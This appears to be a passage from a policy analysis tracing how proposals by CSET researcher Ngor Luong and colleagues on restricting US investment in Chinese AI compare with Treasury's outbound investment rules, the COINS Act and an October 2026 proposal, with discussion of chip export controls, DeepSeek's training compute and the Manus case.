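The summary contains the same mistake that some journalists made. Luong and Konaev write of "funds transferred from investors in China" to American AI companies, but according to the note under their chart, the values are for entire funding rounds, including money from other investors. China's ties with the United States may well have been the largest, but the chart doesn't show how much of the money came from China.

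Luong and Konaev suggested that American restrictions and a slowing economy might push Chinese investors towards Southeast Asia, Latin America or Africa, possibly at the expense of Chinese AI companies. Luong repeated the idea about Southeast Asia in her testimony, and noted that wealthy Chinese were already moving to Singapore.

Chinese investors' private equity and venture deals in the United States fell from $26.11 billion in 2021 to $5.96 billion in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). A lawyer quoted by S&P attributes the drop to tighter US screening of incoming investment, which is separate from the US limits on outbound investment. It is unclear where the money went instead. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, cites a Chinese state media figure of roughly $63 billion in outbound direct investment for the first four months of 2026, but that figure covers all industries and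 countries.

The clearest case is Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents. It raised money from the American venture firm Benchmark, came under political pressure in the United States and relocated to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025 for an estimated $2 billion to $3 billion. Beijing then blocked the purchase and ordered the companies to unwind it, according to Caixin Global's *China Arms Itself With New Legal Tools to Scrutinize Overseas Investment* (2026). Manus fits the prediction only loosely, since it had American backing when it moved and then tried to sell itself to an American company.

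Luong and Konaev had left open how Beijing would balance self-sufficiency against expansion abroad. In 2026 it chose more control. The State Council approved new regulations on outbound investment on 17 April, according to Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment* (2026). They took effect on 1 July. USITO's *Regulations of the State Council on Outbound Investment* (2026) describes 34 articles that replace scattered ministry rules, provide for security reviews of overseas investments, and control the goods, technology and data that go with them. Article 13 bans unauthorised exports of restricted technology, services and data. The regulations also cover individuals, though the law firm Pillsbury says the details for them are still to come. Beijing can retaliate with measures such as trade restrictions if another country discriminates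 against Chinese investors, as Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion* explains.

According to Caixin Global, officials could use the rules against "Singapore-washing", in which a Chinese company registers abroad and moves its technology and staff there. They would probably worry less about a company buying a small stake in a Malaysian start-up. Analysts at the research firm Rhodium, quoted by ThePrint, see the same concern in manufacturing, where Chinese regulators now treat new factories abroad as a possible leak of technology. The government now wants a say in what companies take abroad, although the 2017 plan called for them to "go out".

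### American technology companies in China

Venture stakes are a small part of American business interests in China. In *Which Ties Will Bind?*, Bresnick, Luong and Curlee (2024) looked at 18 American technology companies that had helped Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion, and asked whether they could be expected to help Taiwan in a conflict with China. Maxar and Planet Labs had supplied Ukraine with intelligence and surveillance, Palantir had helped with targeting, and Amazon and Microsoft had protected government data.

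Eight of the 18 companies have extensive economic links with China, according to CSET's *Key Takeaways* from the report: Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Tesla. These links include revenue from Chinese customers and facilities in China. Bresnick told Lawfare that he and his colleagues also examined what the companies had in Russia and Ukraine before the invasion, to see what had influenced their decisions. A company that helped Ukraine might have had little to lose in Russia, whereas Apple or Tesla would risk factories, suppliers and a large market in China.

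Links like these indicate what a company stands to lose, which a government under attack would want to know in advance. They are less useful for predicting what the company would do, because that would also depend on public opinion, American law and Chinese retaliation. Luong reported in *U.S. Big Tech in China*, an article for The Wire China, that most of the big companies were still investing in China despite the difficult conditions. Bresnick's follow-up for CSET in July 2025 found that many were trying to reduce their dependence on China and some had expanded in Taiwan, but most still had stronger ties to the mainland.

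## 2023 to 2026: Luong's proposals and the US restrictions that followed

On 9 August 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum computing and AI. The order treated intangible benefits as part of the threat, according to U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). Weinstein and Luong had done the same in February 2023. Treasury had to write the detailed rules. It published a first draft five days after the order and invited comments until 28 September (U.S. Treasury, 2023).

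### The dispute over "exclusively used"

The draft would have banned investment in companies developing AI software "designed to be exclusively used" for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance purposes. Luong and Weinstein responded in a joint comment with Emily Kilcrease, Tim Fist and Sarah Bauerle Danzman. The group, from CSET, CNAS and the Atlantic Council, objected that most AI is dual-use, with both civilian and military uses, so a ban on exclusively military AI would cover very little. They wanted the ban to cover AI "intended, entirely or in part," for the same purposes.

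4Paradigm, the company with the 2020 army contract, would probably fare differently under the two versions. Luong describes the contract as covering algorithm models and software for classifying metadata and "knowledge discovery". Under Treasury's wording, an American investor could point to 4Paradigm's civilian customers and argue that none of its products were exclusively military. The investor would probably win unless officials treated the army's version as a separate system. Under the replacement wording, the contract would be enough for the restrictions to apply, because 4Paradigm clearly intended part of its work for the army. Neither version would have stopped an investment in 2019, before the contract existed. Even in 2020, an investor might not have known about the contract, since CSET's researchers didn't report it until October 2021.

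*Industry Responses to the U.S. Outbound Investment Regulatory Regime* reports that many businesses supported the narrower wording "exclusively used" over "primarily used", which is itself narrower than "in part". The phrase "in part" also doesn't specify how small a part counts. The Advanced Medical Technology Association feared that the AI notification rules could cover commercial medical products with no military application. Its concern was reasonable, because a model that finds tumours in scans may share much of its code with one that finds vehicles in satellite images.

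CSET's *Comments on Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies* summarises the comment's recommendations beyond this phrase. For AI, the group recommended "defense-in-depth", in which several rules overlap so that one may cover a company that another misses. Besides the new wording, they wanted rules that covered the most advanced models, defined by technical measures, and restricted particular "bad actors". They also asked Treasury to explain how it would treat conglomerates, where one subsidiary might do military work and the others might not.

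Another question was what happens when a company changes its business. Suppose an American fund backs a start-up that makes software for shops, and the start-up wins a military contract before its next funding round. The fund needs to know whether it can keep its shares and whether it can buy more. This is likely to come up because venture funds often invest in the same company several times.

### Restricting companies instead of uses

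In her February 2024 testimony, Luong also recommended an entity-based rule, which would restrict investment according to who develops or uses the AI. With such a rule, the government would not have to decide which systems were military. Luong argued that the organisation behind a system often determines how harmful it is.

A list of organisations would also be fairer to investors. Under an end-use rule, one fund may study a company and decide that the law forbids the deal, while a less careful fund reads the rule differently and invests. The careful fund pays for the research and loses the deal. If the company is on a published list, both funds get the same answer.

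A list leaves out companies that officials haven't noticed yet. The Commerce Department added 4Paradigm to the Entity List in March 2023, more than two years after the army contract. Young companies are even harder to identify because they have little record to examine, and they received most of the American deals that Weinstein and Luong counted. A listed company can also evade the restrictions by changing its name, working through a subsidiary or moving its engineers to a new firm. The government can extend the restrictions to subsidiaries automatically, but investors then have to trace who owns whom, which is some of the work a list was supposed to spare them.

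An entity-based rule therefore makes more sense as an addition to an end-use rule than as a replacement. The 2023 comment proposed an entity-based rule as one of several measures.

### Working with allies

In the testimony, Luong also repeated an earlier call for Washington to work with its allies. By early 2024 the G7 and Britain had agreed in general terms that outbound investment could be a security problem. Luong wanted more specific cooperation, such as sharing information about suspicious deals. Such cooperation could also keep Washington from stretching its jurisdiction too far.

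Bauerle Danzman (2024), in *Statement for the Record*, told the same commission three months later that the United States was the main overseas investor in China, mostly through venture capital, although the flows had fallen substantially. If so, the United States could achieve a good deal alone at first, but allies would become more important if their own investors replaced American ones.

Formal cooperation has been slow. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) reports that the December 2025 law on outbound investment encourages American officials to help allies develop similar programmes. The European Union had only begun considering one in 2025.

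### Chip export controls

Luong also testified that US export controls on advanced chips would probably slow Chinese AI "at least in the short term". Chinese developers of large language models seemed to use Nvidia's chips more often than Chinese ones, and the less advanced Chinese chips were not ideal for training such models. But she expected the controls to put more pressure on Beijing to become self-sufficient.

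DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, a month later. Both came close to the best American models of the time on many tests, which seemed to contradict the first prediction. But DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American controls in 2022 and that Washington restricted a year later. V3 showed how much a good team could do with weakened American chips, but it is little evidence of whether the team could have done the same with Chinese ones. Smuggling has also made the controls less effective. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips.

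The prediction about self-sufficiency has held up better, though the effect of the controls is hard to separate from what Beijing was already doing. The national chip fund's third phase was slightly larger than the first two combined, but the fund began eight years before the main controls. If Luong's 2026 paper is right that Chinese factories can get much of what they need from small open models, limits on advanced chips will do little to slow that part of Chinese AI.

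### The programme in force since January 2025

Treasury revised its investment rules twice before they took effect. In its second draft, from July 2024, it added a test based on the computing power used to train a model, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Restrictions on Outbound Investments Under Proposed Regulations* describes. It published the final rules that November, and the Outbound Investment Security Program began on 2 January 2025. A Chinese AI developer can fall under the rules because of either test:

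| Result | Purpose of the AI system | Computing operations used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Investment banned | Designed exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intended by the developer for such use | More than 10²⁵, or 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences |
| Notice required, if not banned | Designed for one of those uses, or intended for cybersecurity tools or controlling robots | More than 10²³ |

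The words "designed exclusively" remained, but they matter much less because of the alternative that follows them. If 4Paradigm intends a system for the army, the ban applies even though its other customers are civilians. This is close to what Luong and her co-authors had asked for.

The computing test was less successful. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 33 times the threshold for notice but only a third of the threshold for a ban. On this test alone, an American fund could have invested in one of China's best model developers as long as it told Treasury.

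The programme also has an entity-based element. If a Chinese company is on the Entity List or certain other government lists, the programme bans deals that would otherwise only require notice. This covers 4Paradigm too, but the rules generally let Americans buy publicly traded shares, and 4Paradigm's have traded in Hong Kong since September 2023.

In the programme's first 21 months, the US Treasury received about 100 notifications on chips and AI from venture firms, asset managers, banks and individuals. These give the government some of the data that Weinstein and Luong wanted it to collect in a pilot programme. But the restrictions began at the same time as the reporting, so the Treasury didn't have this information when it chose what to ban.

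### The COINS Act

On 18 December 2025 Congress put the programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. Before that, a later president could have ended the programme by revoking Biden's order, but ending it would now take another act of Congress. The law adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems (weapons and vehicles that travel at more than five times the speed of sound) and lets Treasury add other technologies. It also extends the programme beyond China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

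The act also has an entity-based provision, which the law firm Latham & Watkins says covers people and companies that knowingly have "significant operations" in China's defence or surveillance technology sectors. These sectors are close to the military and surveillance concerns raised in the 2023 comment.

Expanding enforcement may be harder than expanding the law. Congress authorised up to $150 million for the programme, but Skadden reported in January 2026 that Treasury had requested less than $10 million, including money for seven new staff.

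### The October 2026 proposal

Treasury proposed new rules under the act on 22 October 2026. It is taking comments until 7 December and must issue final rules by 13 March 2027. The current rules remain in force until then, and the new ones will not apply retroactively, according to *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

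The biggest change for AI is that Treasury would drop both the purpose test and the computing test. WilmerHale (2026), in *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments*, reads the proposal as banning investment in Chinese companies that develop any "super intelligence system". The term is the Trump administration's new name for an AI system and doesn't imply that the system is smarter than people. Stan (2026), in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*, reports from Treasury's fact sheet that investors could no longer make such deals just by notifying the government.

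The definition is very broad. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) says that it includes anything that runs on a model, such as software agents, industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones. Treasury dropped computing thresholds because AI is changing too quickly for one number to identify the advanced models, which fits the DeepSeek example. But the new rule would treat DeepSeek and a maker of warehouse robots alike. Weinstein and Luong's totals were uncertain because it was unclear whether a company that uses AI behind the scenes counts as an AI company. That same question could now decide whether an investment is legal.

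The proposed rule would still exempt some investments, but accounts of the exemption for small deals differ. Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, report that the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. Radar Digital's *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026) says the $50,000 exemption covers only the duty to notify. If so, even a $20,000 stake in a private Chinese AI developer would be illegal.

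Treasury would also rely more on lists, adding the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (the 1260H list) and a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies. A deal that otherwise requires only notification would become illegal if the target or any of its affiliates or subsidiaries appeared on one of the programme's lists. This would partly solve the subsidiary problem, but it would matter less for AI than for other technologies because the general ban would already cover Chinese AI developers.

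Treasury also wants to reach companies that leave China or register elsewhere. The proposal covers companies that a Chinese person can direct through contracts as well as share ownership. Treasury would also consider where a company mainly does business, as well as where it has its headquarters. Rhodium Group thinks this second change is a response to Manus, the AI agent company that moved to Singapore. Treasury had struggled to justify reviewing Benchmark's investment in Manus.

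The table compares the main proposals that Luong made, alone or with co-authors, with what has happened since.

| Proposal | Current rules | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Cover AI intended "in part" for military, intelligence or surveillance use | Largely matched by the test of the developer's intention | No purpose test, because the ban covers all AI |
| Cover advanced models using technical measures | Computing thresholds | No thresholds |
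| Restrict particular organisations | Stricter treatment of companies on certain lists | More lists, but little added effect for AI |
| Coordinate with allies | No common programme | Notices from American executives of foreign companies for some deals |

The resemblances don't show that Treasury took its ideas from the comment, since it heard from many other people and may have reached similar rules anyway. In the last row, the proposal is nearly the opposite of what Luong wanted. Under the current rules, American executives at foreign companies must stay out of deals that the programme would ban. Under the proposal, they would also have to notify Treasury themselves when they knowingly direct a deal that requires notice. The 2023 comment had raised concerns about how broadly Treasury claimed authority over such people.

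### Arguments about the wider ban

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defends the proposal as a way to stop adversaries using American money to develop technologies that threaten national security. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military technology "just as surely as technology transfer can". Bessent also says the proposal would give investors clarity, according to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), a copy of the department's press release. This is plausible for AI, because a fund would no longer have to investigate a model's purpose or estimate its training compute.

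Supporters can also point to the dual-use problem. If officials can't tell which AI the army will use, a general ban means they don't have to make that distinction. Luong had drawn a narrower conclusion from the same problem in 2024, when she asked Treasury to "carefully scope" the programme to keep American help away from military AI and recommended focusing on particular organisations.

*Proposed US investment curbs slammed* (2026), an article from the Chinese state media outlet People's Daily Online, reports that China's commerce ministry opposes the proposal and has reserved the right to respond. It also quotes business figures who say the restrictions would politicise trade without benefiting either side. Beijing's opposition is predictable, but its threat to respond matters because China's new investment regulations give it ways to retaliate.

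Rhodium Group warns that foreign companies might see American executives and investors as a liability, while European and other competitors remain free to do the same deals. It mentions drug companies in particular, since the proposal would also ban investment in much of Chinese biotechnology. Rhodium expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar controls. This would make the coordination Luong recommended more urgent, though some partners might take part because of US pressure rather than by choice.

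In AI, the ban's benefits and drawbacks may both be smaller than this debate suggests. American investors had largely left Chinese start-ups by early 2025, so the ban would mostly keep them from coming back. It could still affect a few promising companies that would gain from an American investor's advice and reputation.

The ban would also make the programme harder to judge. Kilcrease (2024), one of Luong's co-authors on the comment, recommended an independent evaluation of any new investment restrictions. Evaluators would want to know which AI deals Americans still considered and where the money went instead. Notifications now supply a little of that information, but under a general ban investors would stop filing them for most AI deals.
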